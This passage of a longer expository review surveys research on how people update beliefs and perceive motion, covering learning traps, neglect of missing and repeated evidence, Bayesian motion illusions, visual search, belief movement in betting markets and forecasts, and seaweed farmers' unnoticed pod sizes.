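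Attention may depend on prediction errors. In the model from *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting*, a dimension such as shape gains attention when the values learned for its features predict outcomes well. The model has only two simple levels, but it accurately described choices in two independent samples. It also shows how past success can slow later learning. If a person has learned to ignore shape and the task then changes so that shape matters, they will at first learn about shape slowly because its attention weight is small.

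Ignoring some dimensions leaves a learner with less to learn. Three dimensions with three features each allow 27 objects, and ten such dimensions would allow 59,049, so a learner who treated every object as unique would hardly ever meet the same one twice. Learning a value for each feature instead leaves 30 values to learn, and concentrating on one dimension leaves three. The difficulty is choosing the right dimension while still noticing evidence against that choice.

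### Learning traps

Participants in Niv and colleagues' task received an outcome after every choice, so they could regularly discover mistakes. But people who avoid something because they expect it to be bad usually do not find out whether they were right. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied how selective attention and avoidance combine to produce what they call a learning trap, a false belief that persists despite extensive experience.

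In one version of their task, people decide whether to approach or avoid cartoon bees. They lose points for approaching a bee with two legs and single wings, and earn points for approaching any other bee. If they avoid a bee, they neither gain nor lose points, and they do not learn what approaching it would have brought.

Suppose someone loses points to a harmful bee, notices its two legs and from then on avoids every bee with two legs. This rule prevents all further losses. But if the four combinations of legs and wings are equally common, the person also misses a third of the possible gains, because two-legged bees with double wings are harmless. The person never approaches a two-legged bee, so no prediction error corrects the rule. Among the bees the person approaches, the wings make no difference, which seems to confirm that they are irrelevant.

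About 20 per cent of Rich and Gureckis's participants learned the correct rule, while about 45 per cent settled on a rule that used only one of the two relevant features. The latter were typically convinced they had mastered the task. This trap persisted despite several interventions that the researchers had expected to help.

Most people learned the correct rule when they saw the outcome for every bee, including those they avoided. The bees had the same features in both conditions, so their complexity alone cannot explain the trap. People could learn a rule with two features, but they missed the evidence for it when they didn't see the outcomes for the bees they chose to avoid. Farmers who overlook a variable that affects their harvest may face a related problem.

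Seeing another person's choices can also help people escape the trap. When trapped participants watched a learner who used a different rule, a substantial proportion switched to the correct rule, even if the learner's rule was also too simple. People who had already found the correct rule kept it. The trapped participants could evidently use both features once something prompted them to reconsider.

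Part of Rich and Gureckis's evidence about attention came from participants' reports at the end of the experiment. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* instead used an eye tracker in two experiments with 324 participants. Eye movements record attention during learning, though a person can look at a feature without using it. Two visual dimensions determined whether an item brought a gain or a loss, and a third was irrelevant. Many participants in the first experiment again settled on one dimension and missed rewards.

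Whether avoidance is a mistake depends on how confident the learner should be that the bees are harmful. Suppose a learner gains one point for approaching a harmless bee and loses one for approaching a harmful bee, and that every bee of a given type has the same effect. If the learner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that two-legged bees with double wings are harmless, approaching one loses 0.6 points on average. But if it turns out to be harmless, the learner can gain a point from each later bee of that type, so the test is worthwhile if more than three are still to come. If the learner sees only a 2 per cent chance that they are harmless, more than 48 would have to follow.

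A Bayesian learner with a strong enough belief in simple rules could fall into the same trap, but in a long task that belief would have to be very strong. Many people probably never weigh the downside of a test against its benefit, because it doesn't occur to them that the wings might matter.

### Missing and repeated evidence

People can also overlook information when they only have to state a belief and have nothing to gain or lose by exploring. Two experimental economics papers examine evidence that is missing from a sample and evidence that appears in it more than once.

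Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) is about samples that mostly confirm what a person already thinks. Participants estimated an unknown number. After making a first guess, they saw signals selected by whether each one agreed with it. They could correct for this selection by considering which signals were missing.

For example, suppose a computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and a person has to estimate their average. The person guesses that it is above 100 and then sees only the drawn numbers that are above 100. There are four, and they average 130. The two missing numbers must each be 50, 70 or 90, and these values average 70. The best estimate for all six is therefore 110, but someone who considers only the visible numbers will say 130.

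A substantial fraction of Enke's participants used the average of the signals they saw as their estimate. Further treatments suggested that many of them did not think of the missing signals at all. Enke also varied the computational complexity of the problem, which affected how many people made the mistake.

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann studied repeated information in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants again estimated an unknown number, this time from four independent signals. One group saw all four signals. The other group saw the first signal and three messages, each the average of the first signal and one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could use the first signal to work out the other three from the messages.

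Suppose the signals are 100, 20, 40 and 0, which average 40. The second group sees 100, 60, 70 and 50. Someone who averages these numbers gets 70, because the first signal is part of all four and so has five-eighths of the total weight instead of a quarter. News reports that draw on the same original story create the same problem.

Enke and Zimmermann found that many participants neglected the fact that a signal was repeated, so their beliefs moved too far towards it. The size of this error varied greatly between people. Most participants had the mathematical skills to solve the problem, but many approached it wrongly when it became moderately complex. Drawing their attention to the independent signals behind the messages greatly changed their answers.

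These two papers come closer than Mulder's thesis to showing that people neglect information because a task demands too much of them. Participants found it hard to work out where the numbers they saw came from and what followed from that, and many never thought of the relevant question. But the burden was not sensory, since they had only a few numbers to look at.

Neglecting evidence and counting it twice have opposite effects on beliefs. Suppose two independent cues each favour a hypothesis 3 to 1, and the prior odds are even. The posterior odds are then 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. Someone who uses only one cue stops at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. In the regression used for bag experiments, this person's weight on the evidence (a) is 0.5.

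Now suppose the person hears a single cue from two people and counts it twice. The person reaches odds of 9 to 1 when the evidence justifies only 3 to 1, so a is 2. The same reasoning would have been correct if the cues had been independent. A researcher therefore has to know how the cues arose to judge whether an answer of 90 per cent is right, and has to know what the person believed about their origin to judge whether it is reasonable.

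### When ignoring cues is good inference

Simple rules that ignore some information sometimes predict better than methods that use all of it. One such rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable cue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. Another, tallying, counts how many cues favour each option, weighting all cues equally.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love explain this success in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They consider a learner who has a prior about how much weight each cue deserves and estimates the weights from past cases. When the prior is weak, the estimates approach those of ordinary regression, which uses only the past cases. As the prior becomes stronger, the past cases matter less.

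Tallying emerges if the learner knows which way each cue points and has the same infinitely strong prior about the size of every weight. Past cases then cannot change these sizes, so every cue counts equally. Take-the-best emerges from an extreme prior that suppresses the correlations between cues. Parpart and colleagues prove that these simple rules and ordinary regression lie at opposite ends of a continuum of Bayesian models.

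A strong prior can help when a learner has seen few past cases. Suppose that a cue's true weight varies around zero with a variance of 1 across environments, and that the learner estimates it with an error variance of 2. Ignoring the cue gives an average squared error of 1, while using the estimate unchanged gives an error of 2. The Bayesian solution multiplies the estimate by 1/(1 + 2), or one-third, which reduces the error to 0.67. If many past cases reduce the error variance to 0.1, using the estimate unchanged is far better than ignoring the cue, and the Bayesian solution is slightly better still.

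Parpart and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where priors of intermediate strength always did better than either extreme. They conclude that it is never optimal to discard information completely if computation takes no effort. The simple rules perform well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, not because they use less information. The result therefore supports giving uncertain cues less weight, but only the effort saved can justify ignoring them altogether.

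Overlap between cues is another reason to give some of them little weight. Suppose two cues each point to the right hypothesis 75 per cent of the time, and both favour the same one. The correct probability for that hypothesis depends on how often the second cue merely repeats the first.

| Chance that the second cue repeats the first | Correct odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
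| 25% | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 50% | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 90% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 100% | 3 to 1 | 75% |

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the second cue merely repeats the first, someone who ignores it and answers 75 per cent is closer to the truth than someone who treats the cues as independent and answers 90 per cent. If the chance is 90 per cent, considering the second cue is hardly worth the effort.

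This defence does not apply to someone who knows how strong each cue is and that the two are independent. That person has no weights to estimate and no overlap to allow for, so stopping at 3 to 1 wastes evidence. The defence also does not apply to the participants in Enke's experiment, because they could work out what the missing signals implied.

The defence is more plausible for Mulder's pilots. The direction of the aircraft's nose was easy to see and usually close to the direction of travel, while the movement of the tunnel was hard to read. A Bayesian pilot would also have given the tunnel's movement little weight because it was so noisy a cue, though the thesis does not establish how much weight was justified.

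Learning traps are harder to judge. A preference for simple rules is reasonable at the start, when a learner has seen only a few bees. But most people learned the two-feature rule when they saw every outcome, so their preference was weak enough for evidence to change it. In a long task, that gave them a good reason to occasionally approach a bee they would avoid under the simple rule.

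## Perception experiments: misjudged speed and distance

Mulder's pilots made little use of the tunnel's movement because it was hard to read. People who are only watching can misjudge faint motion, usually seeing it as slower than it is and sometimes as going in the wrong direction. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) argue in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* that a Bayesian observer would make the same mistakes if its measurements were noisy and it expected most things to move slowly.

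### From brightness to speed

An image contains no direct measure of speed, so the model calculates it from two gradients of brightness, one across space and one over time at a fixed point. Suppose brightness rises by 2 units per millimetre towards the right, while at one point it falls by 6 units per second. If only the pattern's movement causes this fall, the pattern must be moving to the right at 3 millimetres per second, bringing darker parts past that point.

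Real measurements contain errors, so the model adds bell-curve noise with variance σ². It also adds a prior, another bell curve, centred on zero velocity with variance σp². For motion along a line, the most probable velocity is then

perceived velocity = −Σ(Ix × It) ÷ (ΣIx² + σ²/σp²)

Here Ix and It are the brightness gradients in space and time, and the sums run over all points that move together. The term σ²/σp² comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards zero. Lower contrast reduces the spatial gradients and therefore ΣIx², but leaves σ²/σp² unchanged, so the prior has more influence on faint patterns.

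The same result is easier to read in terms of the measured speed and the variance of its error:

perceived speed = measured speed × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

The fraction is the Bayesian learning rate for a first observation. For a pattern with a true speed of 10 and a prior variance of 25, the average estimate is 8.3 if the noise variance is 5, but only 5 if the noise variance is 25. In this model, reducing the contrast to 45 per cent of its original level lowers the average estimate from 8.3 to 5. These systematic underestimates follow exactly from Bayes' rule.

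The bias makes judgements of fast patterns less accurate and judgements of slow ones more accurate. With a noise variance of 25, the average squared error is 31 for a pattern moving at 10 and 6 for a stationary pattern, compared with 25 for the uncorrected measurement. If speeds in the world follow the prior, the average error over all patterns is 12.5, half that of the uncorrected measurements. An experimenter who tests only fast patterns will therefore see the prior increase error and miss that it reduces error overall.

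### The rhombus that drifts diagonally

The model's best-known example is a thin, slanted rhombus moving horizontally. At high contrast people see it move horizontally, but at low contrast it seems to move diagonally. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at both contrasts.

The illusion arises because a straight edge reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to itself. If an edge slides along its own length, nothing changes in the middle of it. An observer therefore has to combine edges with different orientations. In two dimensions, the model does this by solving a pair of equations for the horizontal velocity vx and the vertical velocity vy:

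(ΣIx² + r) × vx + Σ(Ix × Iy) × vy = −Σ(Ix × It)

Σ(Ix × Iy) × vx + (ΣIy² + r) × vy = −Σ(Iy × It)

Iy is the vertical brightness gradient, and r is σ²/σp². The four edges of a thin rhombus have similar orientations, so they provide strong evidence about motion across the rhombus but very little about motion along it. At low contrast, the prior outweighs the weak evidence and removes most of the motion along the rhombus from the estimate, so the estimated motion is diagonal.

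The table gives solutions for a rhombus that leans at 45 degrees and moves to the right at a speed of 1. The calculation ignores the corners and assumes that the summed squared gradients are 1,000 times r at full contrast, and so 10 times r at a tenth of that contrast.

| Shape | Contrast | Perceived direction | Perceived speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin (edges 20 degrees apart) | Full | 1 degree off horizontal | 0.98 |
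| Thin | One-tenth | 31 degrees off | 0.66 |
| Fat (edges 80 degrees apart) | Full | 0 degrees off | 1.00 |
| Fat | One-tenth | 2 degrees off | 0.83 |

Weiss and his co-authors showed three people low-contrast rhombuses of varying width and asked them to indicate the direction of motion. As the rhombuses got fatter, the perceived direction shifted gradually from diagonal to horizontal, as the model predicts. The researchers chose the model's parameter r to fit the answers, but raising or lowering it tenfold did not change the overall pattern. No value of r makes the model more accurate for thin rhombuses than for fat ones.

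The same equations reproduce several illusions that other laboratories had reported. Low-contrast stripes seem to move more slowly than high-contrast ones, which may help explain why drivers speed up in fog. In another experiment, people saw faint slanted lines as moving up when they were moving down. Researchers had previously explained such results with several rules, each of which worked for only some patterns.

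The model did not fit perfectly, because its judgements of striped patterns depended on both the ratio of the two contrasts and how high they were, whereas people's depended mainly on the ratio. Weiss and colleagues also adjusted r by hand for each experiment and had no direct evidence that people's prior has the shape they assumed.

The paper does not support the claim Tian and colleagues cite it for, that people depart from Bayesian updating by using gradient information. The gradients in the paper are gradients of brightness, which the Bayesian observer uses as evidence. The equations give the most probable velocity directly, so the observer does not improve a guess by taking steps along a gradient of error, as the learners in the movement experiments might. The paper's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the claim, that many motion illusions result from a strategy that is "optimal under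 reasonable assumptions".

The paper is more relevant to systematic over- and underestimation, but Tian and colleagues cite other research on that topic, including work on misjudged tilt in a landing game. Even if they had cited the paper there, it would be an example of a systematic error that follows Bayes' rule. It also concerns perception rather than learning, and it does not establish where the prior comes from.

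### Recovering the prior from people's choices

An explanation that depends on an assumed prior is more convincing if someone can measure that prior. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, tried to do so. The difficulty is that the same bias can come from a strong prior and precise measurements or from a weak prior and noisy ones. In their model, approximately,

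average bias = slope of the logarithm of the prior × noise variance

A bias of −2 could therefore come from a slope of −0.4 and a noise variance of 5, or from a slope of −0.1 and a noise variance of 20. Stocker and Simoncelli told these apart by looking at how consistently people answered, because someone with noisy measurements will often give different answers when the same comparison is repeated.

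Five people judged which of two patches of drifting stripes was moving faster, across 72 combinations of speed and contrast, each shown 80 times. For all five, the prior that best explained their choices fell as speed increased, which supports the main assumption of the earlier model. But at high speeds it fell much more gently than a bell curve would, so these people acted as if fast motion was rare, but not nearly as rare as a bell curve implies.

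The new model, with 18 adjustable numbers, described the choices almost as well as 72 separately fitted curves, which together need 144. The model with a bell-curve prior did much worse, and for some people it was not much better than random guessing. The comparison with guessing is a little harsh, because the procedure concentrated on pairs that looked equally fast, where people's choices are nearly random.

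Stocker and Simoncelli fitted the prior to the same choices it was meant to explain, and they did not compare it with how fast things usually move across the retina. They suggest checking whether each person's prior predicts that person's answers in other motion tasks. Some earlier studies had found that faint patterns look faster at high speeds. The five people in this experiment showed no such effect, but Stocker and Simoncelli point out that their model could have accounted for it with a prior that rises again at high speeds. If the prior can be chosen this freely, the model may explain too much.

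### Slow motion or faint images?

In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) accept that faint patterns look slow because of something people have learned about the world, but doubt that it is the rarity of fast motion. They trained an artificial neural network to identify the speed and direction of moving photographs. All eight speeds were equally common in training, so the network could not have learned that fast motion is rare. It still gave lower speed estimates for low-contrast stripes, and it also showed the rhombus illusion.

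The researchers traced this to a property of natural scenes. Neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so the brightness at each point changes little between frames when an image moves slowly, and more when it moves fast. Faster sequences therefore tend to have higher contrast, measured across space and time. The correlation was weak, at 0.19 over 5,000 sequences, but the network had evidently learned to treat low contrast as a sign of low speed.

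To test this, Rideaux and Welchman changed the training images. When they gave slow sequences more contrast than fast ones, the new network judged faint patterns to be faster. When they changed how common each speed was but not the contrast, the bias towards slow speeds remained, even in a network trained on twice as many of the fastest sequences as the slowest.

They then tried to separate the two explanations in people. If people expect slow motion, a pattern should look slower whenever its speed is harder to judge, whereas a learned link between contrast and speed should have this effect only when contrast is low. Eight people compared a standard pattern with one that had lower contrast or one whose speed fluctuated rapidly around the same average. The low-contrast pattern looked slower (p = 0.002). The fluctuating pattern did not look significantly slower (p = 0.18), although people's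 answers about it were even less consistent than their answers about the low-contrast pattern.

This is evidence against a general prior for slow motion, but it is not conclusive. With eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in the perceived speed of the fluctuating pattern. The conclusion also depends on fluctuation and low contrast creating the same kind of uncertainty. People may have seen the speed clearly at each moment and had trouble only with averaging it, in which case a prior that acts on the speed at each moment would have had little effect.

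Rideaux and Welchman suggest that earlier Bayesian models were right to include prior knowledge but wrong about its source. A Bayesian observer who knew that faint images tend to be slow would treat contrast as evidence about speed, and so would underestimate the speed of a faint pattern. The network makes the same error but learned through small gradient steps, so we cannot tell from the illusions which kind of learning produced them.

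### Misjudged distance

People who underestimate their own speed should also underestimate how far they have travelled. Someone who sees a speed of 10 as 8 will think they have covered 20 metres when they have covered 25. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias*, asked people to travel to a goal in a virtual environment. Participants had to judge their progress from optic flow, the way the scene streams past a moving observer, and they generally went too far.

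Forgetting could produce the same error, because people who gradually lose track of the distance they have covered will think they still have some way to go. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that a prior for slow speeds explained people's errors better than forgetting did.

The two explanations make different predictions about long journeys. If people always see their speed as 80 per cent of its true value, they will overshoot every goal by 25 per cent. Forgetting matters more the further they go. *Perceived travel distance depends on the speed and direction of self-motion* uses a standard formula for it:

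remembered distance = (gain ÷ leak) × (1 − e^(−leak × distance travelled))

The gain is the amount added for each metre travelled, and the leak is the share of the running total lost per metre. With a gain of 1 and a leak of 0.02, a journey of 10 metres feels like 9.1, but one of 40 metres feels like only 27.5. Someone relying on this running total would travel about 11.2 metres before feeling they had reached a goal 10 metres away, and about 80 metres for a goal 40 metres away.

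Other experiments have found the opposite error. *Leaky Integration (And Proactive Memory Distortion) In Non-Visual Path Integration* (2009) recounts that people who passively watch optic flow underestimate how far it would have taken them, but stop too early when they have to travel a given distance. An expectation of slow motion can explain the first result but not the second, because that expectation should make people travel too far.

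Forgetting can explain both errors if people keep track of different things in the two tasks. When they travel to a target, they may remember how far they still have to go and gradually forget part of that distance. With the same gain and leak as above, a person who sets out to travel 40 metres would stop after about 29. This flexibility makes the forgetting account harder to test, since it can predict either error depending on which distance people are assumed to remember. People may also stop early because the decision to stop is itself biased.

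Much of the error in such tasks has no consistent direction. In *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans*, younger and older adults followed winding paths in virtual reality, using both vision and the sensations of their own movement. The researchers separated the participants' errors into a wrong gain, a memory leak, a constant bias and random noise. Accumulated noise was the main source of error, and most of it came from people's sense of their own velocity. An increase in this noise also accounted for most of the decline with age. The finding weakens the case for forgetting as the main source of error. It also shows that people's sense of velocity is uncertain enough for a prior to matter, but it does not establish that they have a prior for slow speeds.

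When people judge which way they are heading, a systematic error also seems to arise after perception, as they translate what they saw into an answer. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* reports that people viewing identical scenes underestimated the heading angle when the range of possible answers was narrower and overestimated it when the range was wider. The researchers could explain this with a Bayesian observer model in which perception stays the same and answers scale with the available range. If they are right, researchers who tested only one range could have found either bias, depending on the range they chose.

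### How close people come to the ideal observer in visual search

People's errors can have a Bayesian pattern even when people don't use the available information as well as possible. Visual search experiments can measure how far people fall short. In the main experiment of *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (Stengård and van den Berg, 2019), 30 people looked at four ellipses and reported whether one was a target. Targets usually tilted clockwise and the other ellipses anticlockwise, but in most conditions the tilts varied enough to overlap. The display lasted either 67 milliseconds or until the person answered. In the brief displays, some ellipses were long and thin, which made their tilt easy to see, and others were rounder.

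The ideal observer calculates a likelihood ratio for each ellipse:

likelihood ratio = e^(2 × observed tilt × average target tilt ÷ variance)

The variance combines the noise in the person's vision with the random variation in the tilts themselves. The observer averages the four ratios and reports a target if the average is above 1. Suppose that targets tilt 5 degrees clockwise and other ellipses tilt 5 degrees anticlockwise. One ellipse appears to tilt 5 degrees clockwise, and the other three, which are round, appear to tilt 5 degrees anticlockwise. The odds of a target are only 1.2 to 1 if the first ellipse is also round, with a variance of 36, but about 65 to 1 if it is thin, with a variance of 9. Someone who responds only to the largest clockwise tilt would treat the two displays alike.

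People's sensitivity, a measure of how well they distinguished displays with a target from those without one, averaged 18 per cent below the ideal observer's. Stengård and van den Berg compared 14 models of how people might have made their decisions. For the brief displays, the best model was an "imperfect Bayesian", which weights each ellipse by its reliability but adds random error and a constant bias to the result. For the unlimited displays, where all ellipses were equally reliable, an imperfect version of the largest-tilt rule did just as well.

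The researchers also estimated how much of the lost performance came from noisy vision and how much from errors in the calculations people made with what they saw. Calculation errors caused about 27 per cent of the loss with brief displays and about 93 per cent with unlimited time. The experiment could not identify the kind of error, because in simulations a mistaken belief about how much the tilts vary had almost the same effect as random calculation errors. A model in which people draw a few samples from the posterior fit the data better than a perfect Bayesian model, but not as well as the imperfect one.

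The estimated shortfall of 18 per cent also depends on how much of people's error can be attributed to other causes. The main analysis limited how much could be attributed to inattention. Without such limits, the estimate fell to 12 per cent, but this required assuming that people were guessing on 14 per cent of trials, and some people on more than half.

Other search experiments have found no shortfall. Zhang and Geisler (2025), in *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, also used displays too brief for eye movements. People did slightly better than the calculated Bayesian optimum, even though they were surprisingly insensitive to targets at the centre of their gaze.

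No one can beat a true optimum, so some assumption behind the calculation must have been wrong. The calculation treated information from different locations as independent, but Zhang and Geisler argue that correlated brain activity contributed to the result. If the same disturbance affects what a person sees at two locations, comparing them can cancel it out. Zhang and Geisler also found that simple, fixed decision rules perform almost optimally in this task. Near-optimal results therefore do not show that people calculate probabilities, just as the shortfall in Stengård and van den Berg's experiment does not show that people use a crude shortcut.

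Rahnev and Denison (2018) advise researchers to stop asking whether perception is optimal, partly because optimality is hard to define, and instead to build detailed models that explain behaviour across many tasks.

When people are free to move their eyes, they also have to decide where to look, and they can choose badly. *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets* (Morvan and Maloney, 2012) describes experiments in which a target could appear in one of three objects. The best place to look changed abruptly once the objects were far enough apart or their size passed a critical value. None of the participants changed strategy, and they did far worse than the ideal observer.

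In *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy*, Zhou and Yu (2021) consider people's strategy for choosing where to look Bayesian but not optimal. Some other studies have concluded that it is optimal, but Zhou and Yu object that the models in those studies mostly ignored memory limits and how long to look at each place, and did not match the details of people's eye movements.

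## Evidence from markets, forecasts, surveys and farms

Researchers can't calculate the best possible answer for an election or a share price, as they can for four ellipses on a screen, because nobody knows exactly how strong each piece of news is. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, found a way to test beliefs about such questions without knowing the right answer. Their test starts from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons are learning something, so they should become more certain on average.

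### Movement and uncertainty

The test compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls:

movement = sum of the squared changes in belief

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

Uncertainty is 0.25 when a belief is at 50 per cent and zero when it is at 0 or 100 per cent. Over any period, a Bayesian's expected belief movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

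Suppose someone's belief that a team will win goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and finally to 1 when the team wins. The movement is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.43, while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.25. This person may still be a perfect Bayesian who watched an unusually dramatic game, because movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average over many paths.

In an example from Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops from 25 per cent to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50 per cent and then goes to either 0 or 100 per cent, a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4.

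For a single change of belief, the difference between the two quantities simplifies to

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2 × old belief − 1) × (old belief − new belief)

Bayesians cannot predict which way their own beliefs will move next, so the last bracket averages zero whatever the old belief was. Under the formula, movement is excessive when beliefs tend to move back towards 50 per cent, and insufficient when they tend to move away from it. Overreaction and base-rate neglect both produce too much movement, so the test alone cannot distinguish them. It also misses some obvious errors, since a person whose belief always went from 50 to 75 per cent would pass because the first bracket is zero at 50 per cent.

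Careless answers can also look like excess movement. If each reported belief contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, every change adds 0.005 to the movement on average. Over 50 changes that adds 0.25, which equals the total movement expected of a Bayesian who starts at 50 per cent.

In the draft, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than their uncertainty fell. Those whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a stable personal habit. Predictions from a computer algorithm for baseball games moved slightly less than their uncertainty fell.

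Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found a far larger excess, with average movement more than five times the average fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. People also revised their expectations more after a wage offer that was higher than expected than after one that was lower, which neither general overreaction nor general underreaction would produce.

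### Bets and options

The draft also covered prices from Betfair, an exchange where people bet against one another on sporting events. After Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal on average, as Bayesian updating predicts, but this average combined two opposite errors.

Augenblick and colleagues divided the same data, over 5 million transactions from about 260,000 events in five sports between 2006 and 2014, by how much of the game had passed. They used elapsed time as a proxy for signal strength, as in their basketball experiment. In all five sports, the beliefs implied by prices moved too much early on and too little later, although in ice hockey the shortfall did not last through the final period. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, about when it had for fans in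 the experiment.

They then did the same with options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using daily prices from 1996 to 2018. An option's payout depends on where the index stands on a fixed date. By combining options, a trader can build a bet that pays $1 if the index ends within a certain range, and the price of that bet serves as a probability. Over the last 100 trading days before the payout date, these probabilities kept moving back and forth, while uncertainty hardly fell at first. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty until the last ten days or so, when it dropped to the same level or below.

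To measure the pattern, the researchers split each kind of event into 24 periods and fitted a straight line relating average movement to the average fall in uncertainty. For a Bayesian market, the line would have a constant of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Market | Events | Constant | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 175,026 | 0.0009 | 0.92 |
| Basketball | 48,430 | 0.0018 | 0.81 |
| Ice hockey | 19,445 | 0.0018 | 0.95 |
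| Baseball | 16,536 | 0.0026 | 0.89 |
| American football | 3,212 | 0.0015 | 0.91 |
| S&P 500 options | 955 | 0.0065 | 0.68 |

A constant of 0.0018 is the movement produced when a belief rises by 3 percentage points and falls back without anyone having learned anything. On the line for basketball, movement is 17 per cent too high in a period when uncertainty falls by 0.005, and 10 per cent too low when it falls by 0.02.

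Prices are an imperfect measure of beliefs, however. Investors value an extra dollar more when the market has crashed, so they pay more for a bet that pays out in a crash. If a crash and a boom are equally likely but a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in a crash, prices imply a 60 per cent chance of a crash even though everyone believes it is 50. A price also depends on who is trading, and speculation can make it react more strongly to news than any individual's belief does.

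Augenblick and colleagues answer that they compare early and late prices within the same market. A constant distortion cannot make the error change direction. They also corrected the option prices for risk aversion in dozens of ways, with almost no effect on the result. With their preferred correction, the slope is 0.73 instead of 0.68.

Trading noise is a more serious problem for the early part of the pattern. Noise of a constant size would add movement in every period and would be most visible when little real news arrives. It could therefore explain some of the excess movement far from the outcome, but it cannot explain why beliefs move too little near the end. So the shortfall is the safer finding, and it agrees with most laboratory work.

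The same explanation might reconcile two older findings about share prices. They tend to underreact to a company's earnings announcement, but often seem to overreact to a series of good news. Augenblick and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that an announcement is strong evidence about the near future, whereas even a series of good news is fairly weak evidence about the long run.

### Professional forecasters

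Economic forecasts avoid the problem of prices because forecasters state what they expect. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) studied two long-running American surveys, each with about 40 participants at a time. Together the surveys provided 22 series of forecasts on subjects such as growth, unemployment and interest rates.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko introduced the test, which checks whether revisions to forecasts predict the errors that follow. If forecasters use their information well, the revisions don't predict the errors. If outcomes tend to fall short of forecasts that were raised, the forecasters revised too much.

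Individual forecasters typically overreacted to news, by about 50 per cent in the model that Bordalo and colleagues fitted. If the news justified raising a growth forecast from 2 to 3 per cent, such a forecaster would raise it to 3.5. But the consensus, the average of all the forecasts, usually moved too little.

Individual forecasters can overreact while their consensus underreacts, because they have different information. Suppose growth will be 1 point higher than everyone expected, and each forecaster has a private clue so noisy that it deserves a weight of only 0.25. If everyone uses their clue correctly, the errors in the clues cancel out and the consensus rises by 0.25 points. If everyone overreacts by half, it rises by 0.375 points, still far less than the full point that the pooled clues would justify. A researcher who looked only at the consensus would wrongly conclude that each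 forecaster underreacts.

The apparent overreaction of individual forecasters has other possible explanations. Forecasters may compete to be the most accurate, and when only the winner gains, they have a reason to stand out by relying more on private information. Their published forecasts would then be more extreme than their beliefs. Others have proposed that forecasters overestimate how precise their own information is, which would be a real mistake but a different one from that in Bordalo and colleagues' model. Errors in recording forecasts can also look like overreaction, since a figure that is too high makes both the upward revision and the later shortfall look larger. Bordalo and colleagues checked for measurement error, small samples and unusual incentives, and kept their conclusion.

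Forecasters do not always overreact. In the 2020 study, individuals underreacted in a few series, including short-term interest rates, and other researchers found underreaction in analysts' forecasts of company earnings one year ahead. In a 2022 review for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer still argued that overreaction is central to explaining puzzles in finance and macroeconomics.

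Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. According to Augenblick and colleagues, studies consistently find that overreaction weakens in more persistent series, where changes last longer, and often turns into underreaction when changes are almost permanent. They think insensitivity to signal strength could also explain this pattern. A lasting change is stronger evidence about next year than a passing one, so someone who treats every change as moderately lasting will overreact to passing changes and underreact to lasting ones. This explanation still needs a worked-out model of forecasting.

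### What the seaweed farmers did not notice

Traders and forecasters at least know which news to watch, whereas seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, had grown their crop for an average of 18 years without noticing a factor that affected their harvest. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) describes how these farmers cut seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later.

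Almost all of the 489 farmers surveyed could state the distance between their lines, but 86 per cent could not say how big their pods were, and 87 per cent would not guess the best size. The pods weighed 106 grams on average and varied widely, even within a single farmer's plot, so the farmers were unintentionally testing different pod sizes every season.

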